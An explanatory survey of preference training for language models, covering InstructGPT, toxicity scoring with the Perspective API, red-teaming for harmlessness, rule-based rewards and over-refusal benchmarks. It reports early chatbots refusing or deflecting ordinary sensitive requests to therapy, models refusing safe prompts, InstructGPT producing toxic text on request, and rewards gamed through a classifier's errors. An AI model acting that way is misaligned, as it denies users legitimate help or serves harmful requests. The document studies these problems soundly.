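On tasks such as summarization, where a reply should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022.

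The models also learned habits from the people who judged them. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, such as the density of the cannonball. The researchers suspected that this happened because they had told labelers to reward humility about what is known. The reward model would have learned to give hedged answers higher scores, and training on those scores would have taught InstructGPT to hedge.

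Bai and colleagues skipped imitating human demonstrations and relied on reinforcement learning. They ran a weekly cycle of fresh comparisons for about five weeks, and it produced clearly better models. They let workers chat with several versions of the policy at once, partly because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, so a single version would have produced a narrow set of comparisons.

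To compare their models with people, the researchers hired well-reviewed writers on Upwork to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant, then had the models answer the same prompts. For each prompt, they generated 17 replies and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle, to avoid showing only the best. Workers preferred the replies from the model trained to be both helpful and harmless to the writers' replies about 57 percent of the time. For the model trained only to be helpful, it was 51 percent.

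The researchers warned against reading much into this. They thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and that they could easily have written harder ones on which people would win. They also doubted that this kind of help from an assistant would have much practical value, and expected their models to do much worse than a skilled human assistant working by chat.

One of their examples, a prompt asking for the origin of the word "gaol" (an old spelling of "jail"), suggests another reason for caution. The model's answer was fluent but contained subtle mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would miss without a reference book. Workers who don't look the word up can't choose an answer for its accuracy, whether they are supplying training data or judging the final model.

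### Who was judging

A win rate of 85 percent is good evidence that training worked as intended, because the prompts came from customers whose requests the researchers had kept out of the training data. It is weaker evidence that people in general would find the model more helpful. The main judges were the same contractors whose choices had trained the reward model, so any unusual preference they shared, such as for cautious answers, would have shaped InstructGPT's training and then raised its win rate.

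Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the 40 labelers who supplied its training data. They used a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, which rules out that possibility. But the new labelers came from the same two companies, did the same kind of paid work, and were also judging replies to other people's requests.

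The customers were also a select group. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased it toward the employees' networks. The researchers said they had trained the model on the preferences of a specific group for a specific use, and did not claim that it was the right group.

Win rates also don't measure how much better the preferred reply was. A model that is slightly better on almost every prompt can win 85 percent of comparisons, and so can one that is far better on most prompts but seriously wrong on the rest. Labelers also judge business advice without trying it, so someone would have to follow up with the person who asked for it to learn whether it helped.

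### The alignment tax

While customers' requests were going better, InstructGPT was getting worse at some standard tests of language ability. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give developers a reason to use models without such training. These are the scores for the versions with 175 billion parameters, tested without worked examples in the prompt:

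| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with simple calculation) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the researchers' partial fix. Alongside the reinforcement learning updates, they continued to train the policy to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight pretraining examples for every reply. This added a third term to the objective:

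average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

They set γ, the weight of the new term, to 27.8. The term recovered most of the loss in reading comprehension and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It did little for DROP, but most of the loss there was already present in the model trained only to imitate demonstrations, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. Labelers liked the model about as much with the extra term as without it.

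The researchers also tried a larger KL penalty, raising β to 100 times its usual value in the smallest model. Reward fell significantly, and the test scores still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty only compares the two models on replies to the training prompts. If customers rarely ask for translation from French, the policy can get worse at it without increasing the penalty. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of language.

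Bai and colleagues found that the effect of preference training on a model's other abilities depended on its size. Their small models got worse on most tests, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without worked examples and did about as well as before with them. Preference training on ordinary conversation also made large models already trained on code better at programming, though the gain was modest and a well-chosen prompt for the original code model did slightly better. The comparison may have been unfair to the small models, since nearly all the human feedback concerned replies written by the largest one, but the results still show that preference training doesn't have to make a model less capable.

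### Preference training in current pipelines

Preference training was once the main stage after pretraining but is now one of several. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes how developers combine it with supervised fine-tuning and RLVR in various orders. Preference training, whether by PPO, DPO or a related method, mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, and improves ability to a lesser extent.

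One of Lambert's examples shows what the preference stage is for. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply says "You'll be fine" and tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick practice run and a couple of points to get across, and recommends rest. The advice is nearly the same, and no answer key could rank the two replies, but many people would much prefer the second.

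Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release, many companies believed supervised fine-tuning would be enough without preference training. He says the doubts lasted longest among open projects, which could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that the data cost. By late 2023, he writes, preference training had become a basic requirement for releasing a good model. Meta's Llama 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Tülu 3 are among the models whose published recipes include it.

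A related disagreement is about whether such training teaches a model anything new. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used so little data and computation compared with pretraining. The formula for the best policy fits this view, since it multiplies the reference model's probabilities, and a reply with zero probability stays at zero. But it can make a very rare reply common, which may let the model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail.

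Lambert accepts the idea for light training but thinks it breaks down as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Most of that new spending is on reasoning and checkable tasks. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open reasoning model released in December 2025, was trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 200 processors.

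## Training a chatbot to avoid toxic replies

Rewarding helpfulness does little to discourage abusive replies, because a user may ask for an insult. Developers who want less toxic replies need another signal, which can come from a classifier that scores text for toxicity, people who try to provoke the model and compare its replies, or a judge that applies written rules. The human comparisons and written rules also serve the broader aim of harmlessness, which includes avoiding both insults and harmful content that is politely worded, such as a plan for a bank robbery.

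### Scoring toxicity automatically

For most of the past decade, researchers measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

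In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used these scores to build a test for language models. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and cut each sentence in half. A model gets the first half and continues it 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. The test counts how often at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher.

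GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87 percent of the toxic openings and 50 percent of the harmless ones. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a model would reach 50 percent by writing something toxic in less than 3 percent of attempts. Even that rate would produce a lot of abuse in a chatbot with millions of users.

Banning a list of swearwords and slurs reduced GPT-2's figure for harmless openings only slightly, from 48 percent to 43 percent, while further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23 percent.

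The researchers also checked the classifier, Perspective, against their own judgment and agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents but only 80 of 100 texts written by GPT-2. Perspective was trained on comments that people posted online, and it was less reliable on text from a language model.

### InstructGPT followed bad instructions too

Ouyang and colleagues used the same prompts to find out whether training for helpfulness had made InstructGPT less toxic. The answer depended on what they told it to do:

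- When they asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.
- With no such instruction, it had no advantage over GPT-3.
- When they asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Labelers rated outputs for 1,729 of the prompts, with and without the request for respect, and their ratings confirmed the first two results.

We should expect this because the reward made InstructGPT better at following instructions, and a request for abuse is also an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues had not trained the model to refuse such requests, and they described its tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. They also noted that a blanket ban would be difficult because a developer may have a good reason to want toxic examples, such as adding them to another system's training data.

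The model trained only to imitate demonstrations was the least toxic in the comparison, but labelers liked its outputs least and rated them the worst continuations of the prompts. The researchers suspected that it was writing very short or broken text, which is unlikely to be toxic. A low toxicity score therefore means little without a measure of the text's quality.

### The classifier's score as a reward

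A developer can compute the reward directly from the classifier's score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, where they trained GPT-2 Large with PPO. The reward for a reply *y* was 1 − T(*y*), where T(*y*) is Perspective's toxicity score for that reply. They didn't need to collect comparisons or train a reward model.

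They also tried giving a reward after each sentence. The reward for sentence *j* is the amount by which it lowers the score of the reply so far:

*r*_j = T(first *j* − 1 sentences) − T(first *j* sentences)

Suppose a reply scores 0.05 after its first sentence, 0.60 after its second and 0.55 after its third. If an empty reply scores 0, the three rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, so the second sentence receives nearly all of the penalty. The rewards add up to −0.55, exactly 1 less than the whole-reply reward of 0.45. That difference is the same for every reply, so both methods rank replies in the same order. The sentence rewards only give the policy extra information about where a reply went wrong.

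This made a large difference. The table compares models trained with the two rewards to the original model and to DExperts, a method that steers a model's word choices as it writes, without reinforcement learning. The toxicity figure is the highest score among four replies to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a lower number suggests more fluent writing.

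| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Reward for the whole reply | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, although the researchers had to query the classifier more often. The experiment's weakness is that Perspective both supplied the reward and graded the result. The table can't show how much of the improvement came from less abusive text and how much from text that the classifier wrongly scored as less toxic.

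*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared a classifier's toxicity scores with people's ratings. Its methods used classifiers, but not reinforcement learning, to remove toxic documents from the training data, discard toxic outputs and steer the model away from toxicity as it wrote. The strongest combinations cut the share of toxic openings that led to a toxic continuation from 87 percent to 8 percent. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per method. On average, their ratings improved along with the classifier's, so the models really had become less toxic. But when a continuation from a strongly detoxified model still got a high toxicity score, people often disagreed with the classifier.

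This is partly because of how Jigsaw scaled its scores, which according to Hartmann and colleagues was based on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70 percent chance that a text in that collection is toxic. In a collection where only one text in twenty is toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 11 percent. As a model writes fewer toxic replies, false alarms make up a larger share of its high scores, and further training would mostly teach it to avoid whatever triggers them.

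### Paying people to provoke the model

A classifier trained on rude comments can't recognize a polite explanation of how to rob a bank. For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had workers try to get harmful replies out of the model, which is called red-teaming. These sessions ran like the ones for helpfulness, except that at each turn the worker picked the *more harmful* reply. The researchers collected about 44,000 of these comparisons and trained reward models to prefer the other reply.

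Asking workers to choose the more harmful reply let them push an attack as far as it would go. In early trials, workers had to provoke the model but choose its least harmful reply, which confused some of them and led to mistakes in the data.

Bai and colleagues then tested how far helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix in steps of 10 percent from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, picking the wrong reply more often than the right one. If someone asks for help with a robbery, for example, the reply with the better plan is both more helpful and more harmful, so a model trained only on helpfulness will score it higher.

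Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could learn both, and large models did so more easily. When the researchers gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5 percent for one with 52 billion. They suggested that the larger models were better at judging whether a request was reasonable and scoring the replies accordingly.

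### Recommending therapy to everyone

Even with a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, many of Bai and colleagues' early policies were close to useless on sensitive subjects. They gave the same exaggerated answer to every sensitive question, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For example, a user who asked for help with a letter to an estranged brother might well have been referred to a counseling service instead of getting help with the letter.

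The researchers attributed this to harmlessness being much easier to learn. A policy can get a very good harmlessness score by recognizing a risky request and saying it can't answer, whereas a good helpfulness score requires a good answer. By the end of training, the policy had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range seen in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

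The labeling method made this worse because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, which left few examples of how to handle a bad request well after the first turn. The policy learned from this data what to avoid, but not what a good answer looked like. The researchers wanted something closer to what they called a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, but their data contained little that could help a model learn to do this.

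They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply in future red-teaming sessions.

Another option was to screen requests before the chatbot answered them. Bai and colleagues measured how far the network's internal representation of a request was from its representations of ordinary requests for help. Given one harmful request and one ordinary one, this method picked out the harmful one about 85 percent of the time without having seen any harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, it did so 94 percent of the time. But a screen like this can only block a harmful request, not help the chatbot reply to it.

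### Setting a limit on harm

A combined score always lets more of one quality make up for less of the other. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Their labelers judged helpfulness and harmlessness independently and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. One network learned a reward R for helpfulness and another learned a cost C for harm. Training then looks for the policy that

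maximizes the average of R, while keeping the average of C at or below a limit *d*

The policy trains on R − λC, and the software adjusts λ as training proceeds. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and the penalty for harm grows. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls, and a policy that is already safe enough gains less and less from extra caution, which addresses the therapy problem. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53 percent to under 3 percent, and the replies became more helpful. But the limit applies only to the average, so many very safe replies can offset a few dangerous ones.

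### Judging replies by written rules

The question "Which reply is more harmful?" is vague, so even careful people may have different harms in mind when they answer it. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind replaced it with 23 specific rules for a chatbot named Sparrow, including rules against threats and against claiming to be human. They asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, then to say whether it had. A network trained on these answers estimated the chance that a new reply broke a given rule, and Sparrow's reward combined this estimate with ordinary preferences. People who tried to make the trained model break a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time.

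People still had to judge every example for Sparrow. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, used an AI model to label harmlessness instead. First, the chatbot criticized and rewrote its own replies according to a short list of principles, and it learned to imitate the improved versions. Then an AI judge compared pairs of replies, each time using a principle drawn at random from the list, and a reward model learned from its choices. One aim was to stop the chatbot from dodging difficult questions. It did engage more, but chatbots trained this way for too long started adding stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

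*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) gives another reason for writing rules down. Some of OpenAI's labelers had preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US hotline, which didn't help users in other countries. Correcting this would have required new labels, whereas a developer can edit a rule quickly. OpenAI's system breaks the desired behavior into small statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply judges the user". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and a weighted sum of its answers is added to the helpfulness reward. The desired behavior depends on the request, so a refusal raises the reward when someone asks for help with a serious crime and lowers it when the request is harmless. On a measure that combined avoiding unsafe replies with avoiding needless refusals, this method scored 97.1, compared with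 91.7 for training on human safety labels.

These methods still depend on deciding which requests to refuse, and many requests can't be sorted that way. A question about how much energy it takes to set off a firework could come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a training method that grades the answer instead of the request. It multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A detailed and dangerous answer might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that gives general safety advice, leaves out the dangerous specifics and explains why might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favors the most useful reply that is still safe, which is much like the hostage negotiator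 behavior that Bai and colleagues had wanted.

Rules narrow the judge's task, but applying them is less mechanical than checking a sum. Someone has to choose the rules, and a model has to assess whether each reply is threatening or judgmental. Even DeepSeek, which used a program to check R1's answers when training it on mathematics, used a learned reward model for safety.

### Counting needless refusals

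Developers can easily miss over-refusal, because a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote XSTest to detect it. The test has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program. It also has 200 prompts that a chatbot should refuse, so a model can't do well just by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38 percent of the safe prompts outright.

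In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui, Chiang and colleagues tested many more models on a much larger set of borderline prompts, which language models had helped to write. The models that were best at rejecting toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This suggests that many developers made their models safer partly by making them more likely to refuse in general, although a comparison between models can't show that this was unavoidable.

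More recent figures from developers are far lower. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models refused well under 1 percent of harmless requests in its own tests. The models might do worse on XSTest, which was deliberately worded in ways likely to confuse a chatbot. A refusal rate depends heavily on how the questions were chosen, so figures from different tests shouldn't be compared directly.

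### Different people find different things toxic

So far we have assumed that people can say which replies are toxic. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing but no slurs, and five were inoffensive posts in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and spelling. The participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

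Participants' ratings were closely related to their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the same posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. More conservative participants were more likely to find the African American English posts toxic, and those with more traditional values were more bothered by swearing. Race made less difference. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 and white participants 3.59.

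Fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow test, so Sap and colleagues had another 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people rating each post, as in an ordinary labeling project. Participants who scored higher on racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts milder ratings. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were also closer to the ratings of participants who had scored high on racist beliefs.

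Some of these differences are matters of taste, such as whether swearing about a mosquito bite is offensive. But few developers would want to treat a racist's view of a racist post as just another preference. Developers therefore have to decide whose judgment should count, however much data they collect. Averaging all the ratings doesn't avoid that decision, because the average depends on whom they hired. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that for text affecting a minority group, the opinions of labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

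### What detoxified models stop understanding

Labelers' mistakes also affect what a model can write and understand. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and tested the results on harmless tweets. One method raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety closer to standard usage. It raised perplexity by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

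Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, it was almost 400 times as high. Few developers would release such a model, but crowdworkers also noticed the problem at ordinary settings. When they compared continuations, they found that all the detoxified models changed the subject more often after an opening in African American English.

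Xu and colleagues traced this to the labels. Many labelers don't know the dialect and mistake it for rudeness. Abuse also often targets minorities, so the names of those groups appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Xu and colleagues also note that Microsoft's chatbot Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

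Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods and data. Their detoxified models lost the most ability on text about marginalized groups and text written in those groups' dialects. Their strictest filter kept 22 percent of the training documents, and the model couldn't learn from any text the filter removed by mistake.

Neither group used reinforcement learning, so their figures don't show how much damage a toxicity reward would do. But a policy rewarded by the same classifier would also be rewarded for avoiding certain dialects and subjects. A KL penalty would slow this shift but wouldn't remove the incentive. The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem, because average toxicity and fluency can both look good while the model gets worse for a minority of its users.

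### The end of the Perspective API

The Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity tool. The company is not directly helping users move to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Some used it for both purposes on the same model. If the service wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, the filter removes that dialect from such a model's training data, and the model then scores better in the evaluation for not using it.

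Jigsaw also retrained the classifier over the years without labeling the versions. When other researchers rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic openings fell by 49 percent. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark. It is therefore not safe to compare toxicity figures from different years, including several in this section.

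Hartmann and colleagues don't think any existing classifier can satisfactorily replace Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which developers can download, take a written definition of harm along with the text, so each developer has to decide how to define harm. The researchers add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

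Before the shutdown, they saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective. But reinforcement learning needs scores for the new replies a chatbot writes during training, so after this month nobody will be able to repeat Wu and colleagues' experiment with the same reward.

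## Why readers' preferences are hard to learn

Labelers disagree about ordinary replies as well as toxic ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and that a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63 percent of the time, but that figure comes from only about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward models also did worse on them than on the full test set. How much a reward model can learn from such labels depends on why people disagree.

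### Mistakes and tastes

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each labeler independently finds it with probability *p*. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 73 percent means that

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73

which gives a *p* of about 0.84. In that case more labels solve the problem. The majority of three labelers would be right 93 percent of the time, and the majority of five 97 percent.

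Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but in each comparison 84 percent of readers prefer one reply and 16 percent prefer the other. Two readers picked at random again agree 73 percent of the time. The equation is the same, except that *p* is now a share of readers. Hiring more labelers would measure the 84 percent more precisely, but 16 percent would still prefer the other reply. We would also see 73 percent agreement if readers were unanimous on 46 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

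The agreement rate alone can't show whether labelers disagree because their tastes differ or because someone made a mistake. Asking the same person twice can help, since people tend to repeat their tastes but not their mistakes. Looking for patterns in who disagrees and about what can also help. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the sources of disagreement among labelers and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. The sources include ambiguous text, badly designed tasks and differences between labelers, and they can combine. For example, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently.

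Real labels reflect both people's mistakes and their tastes. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This hints at mistakes in the labels, since we would expect it if training had averaged out some of the individual workers' errors, but a slight difference on 320 comparisons is weak evidence.

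### Two groups and one score

Differences in taste cause trouble when developers pool everyone's choices. Suppose 60 percent of readers like short replies and choose the shorter of two replies nine times in ten. The other 40 percent like detail and choose the shorter reply only one time in ten. Across all readers, the short reply wins

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

or 58 percent of the time. A reward model trained on these choices learns a score gap of log(0.58/0.42), which is 0.32. Within each group the gap would be 2.2, in opposite directions. The pooled score therefore describes a mild liking for short replies that no reader in the example has.

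Two random readers from this population would agree only 51 percent of the time, so their labels would look almost random. But a reader asked the same question twice would give the same answer 82 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the small gap, as it did with the two openings of the letter. If the reference model writes short and long replies equally often, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

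| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Share of short replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT's value) | nearly 100% |

With strong training, the chatbot gives everyone the short reply, including the 40 percent of readers who would reject it nine times in ten. Readers then get the reply they would have chosen 58 percent of the time. A chatbot that knew each reader's group could raise this to 90 percent. Even with only one earlier choice from each reader, it could guess the reader's group correctly 90 percent of the time and give the preferred reply 82 percent of the time. Real tastes differ in many more ways, so a real chatbot would need more evidence about each person.

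### What a single score assumes

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices satisfy a few conditions, a single numerical scale, called utility, can describe them. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of a course based on his textbook that RLHF relies on this result even though essentially none of the conditions hold for the people who label replies.

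One difficulty is that a reward model has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number, and labelers weigh these differently. Different people's preferences are hard to combine. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few basic standards of fairness.

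Preferences also change with time and context. Lambert points out that they can shift during and after labeling, and that they depend on how the interface frames the choice. But developers collect a label once and train on it repeatedly. Someone who chooses a cheerful reply while working through a hundred paid comparisons may not want cheerfulness when writing to an estranged brother.

The scores also require transitive choices, so they can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Individuals sometimes have such preferences when the options are complicated, but a group can have them even if every member is consistent. Imagine three drafts of the letter, which open with an apology, a shared memory or a suggestion to meet, and three groups of readers of equal size:

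- One group ranks them apology, memory, meeting.
- Another ranks them memory, meeting, apology.
- The last ranks them meeting, apology, memory.

Two-thirds of readers prefer the apology draft to the memory draft, two-thirds prefer the memory draft to the meeting draft, and two-thirds prefer the meeting draft to the apology draft. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these preferences best by giving all three drafts the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, so the reward model learns nothing from the readers' two-to-one preferences.

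Reward models are still useful because they predict individual choices well above chance. But the mathematical guarantees of reinforcement learning apply to a fixed, known reward, and Lambert notes that RLHF uses the training methods without those guarantees.

### A test of literary judgment

Reward models might do well on standard tests mainly by detecting errors. To test this, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They tried to make the texts in each pair differ only in literary quality.

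Two writing instructors drafted assignments in 51 categories, such as a eulogy or a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every assignment. Software discarded about 15 percent of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the assignment. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the responses were similar in length.

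Four standard reward models, which output only a score, chose the annotators' favorite 52.7 percent of the time on average. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9 percent. The researchers also tested three versions of RM-R1, a reward model that writes out its reasoning first:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models, average of four | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen version, 7 billion parameters | 56.8 | 50.3 |
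| RM-R1, DeepSeek-Qwen version, 14 billion parameters | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 version, 7 billion parameters | 81.8 | 73.3 |

According to the paper's summary, reasoning reward models reach 81.8 percent accuracy, but that figure is one model's result in one language. The six RM-R1 results average about 65 percent. Reasoning alone can't explain the high score, because the two versions with 7 billion parameters both reason, yet their English scores are 25 points apart. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored 48.1 percent in English. We can't tell from this comparison whether the best model succeeded because of its starting model, its training data or something else.

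The texts were not equal in length either. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, and the medians were 962 and 792. A judge could therefore gain some accuracy just by choosing the longer text. The results also probably contain a copying error, because two different reward models have almost identical English scores in all eight genres.

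Accuracy varied widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, one standard reward model scored 18.2 percent and another 81.8 percent. But almost all the scores in that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that it had only 11 pairs and that these models got 2 and 9 of them right. Guessing would produce a result at least that lopsided about 7 percent of the time, so we should expect a few such results across many models and genres. The low scores on English scripts are harder to attribute to chance, because 13 of the 14 language-model judges disagreed with the annotators more often than they agreed.

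The benchmark is good evidence that standard reward models miss qualities that trained readers recognize. It is much weaker evidence about differences in taste, because the researchers removed the pairs that most divided annotators and gave all annotators the same scoring guide. The guide itself included some literary preferences, such as one against starting every paragraph with a subheading. A model could score 100 percent without being able to predict which readers would have preferred the other text.

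Newer judges have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge configurations on 526 of the same pairs and found accuracies between 51 and 64 percent. Reversing the order of the two texts changed Kimi-K2.6's choice on 11 percent of pairs, GPT-5.2's on 46 percent and the older GPT-4o-mini's on 79 percent. A judge whose choice usually depends on the order gives very little information about the writing.

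### Length, lists and a confident tone

Readers and judges who find it hard to compare the substance of two replies can still see which one is longer or better organized. *From Lists to Emojis* describes a preference for lists, links, bold text and emojis in both people and reward models. Even when less than 1 percent of the training comparisons favored a format, the reward model could pick up a strong bias toward it. A few labelers who like bullet points could therefore influence a chatbot's replies to everyone.

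Some of these preferences come at the expense of accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges better at catching the errors but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings. People who don't notice an error will give the answer a good score for accuracy too. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges also put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following.

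*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) measured how features of replies were related to people's ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Extra length, numbered points and closing questions such as "Would you like to know more?" were associated with higher ratings. Disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" were associated with lower ratings, and refusals with even lower ones. But together these features explained only 6 percent of the variation in ratings. The researchers had told the models to keep replies under about 50 words, which limited how much length could affect the ratings.

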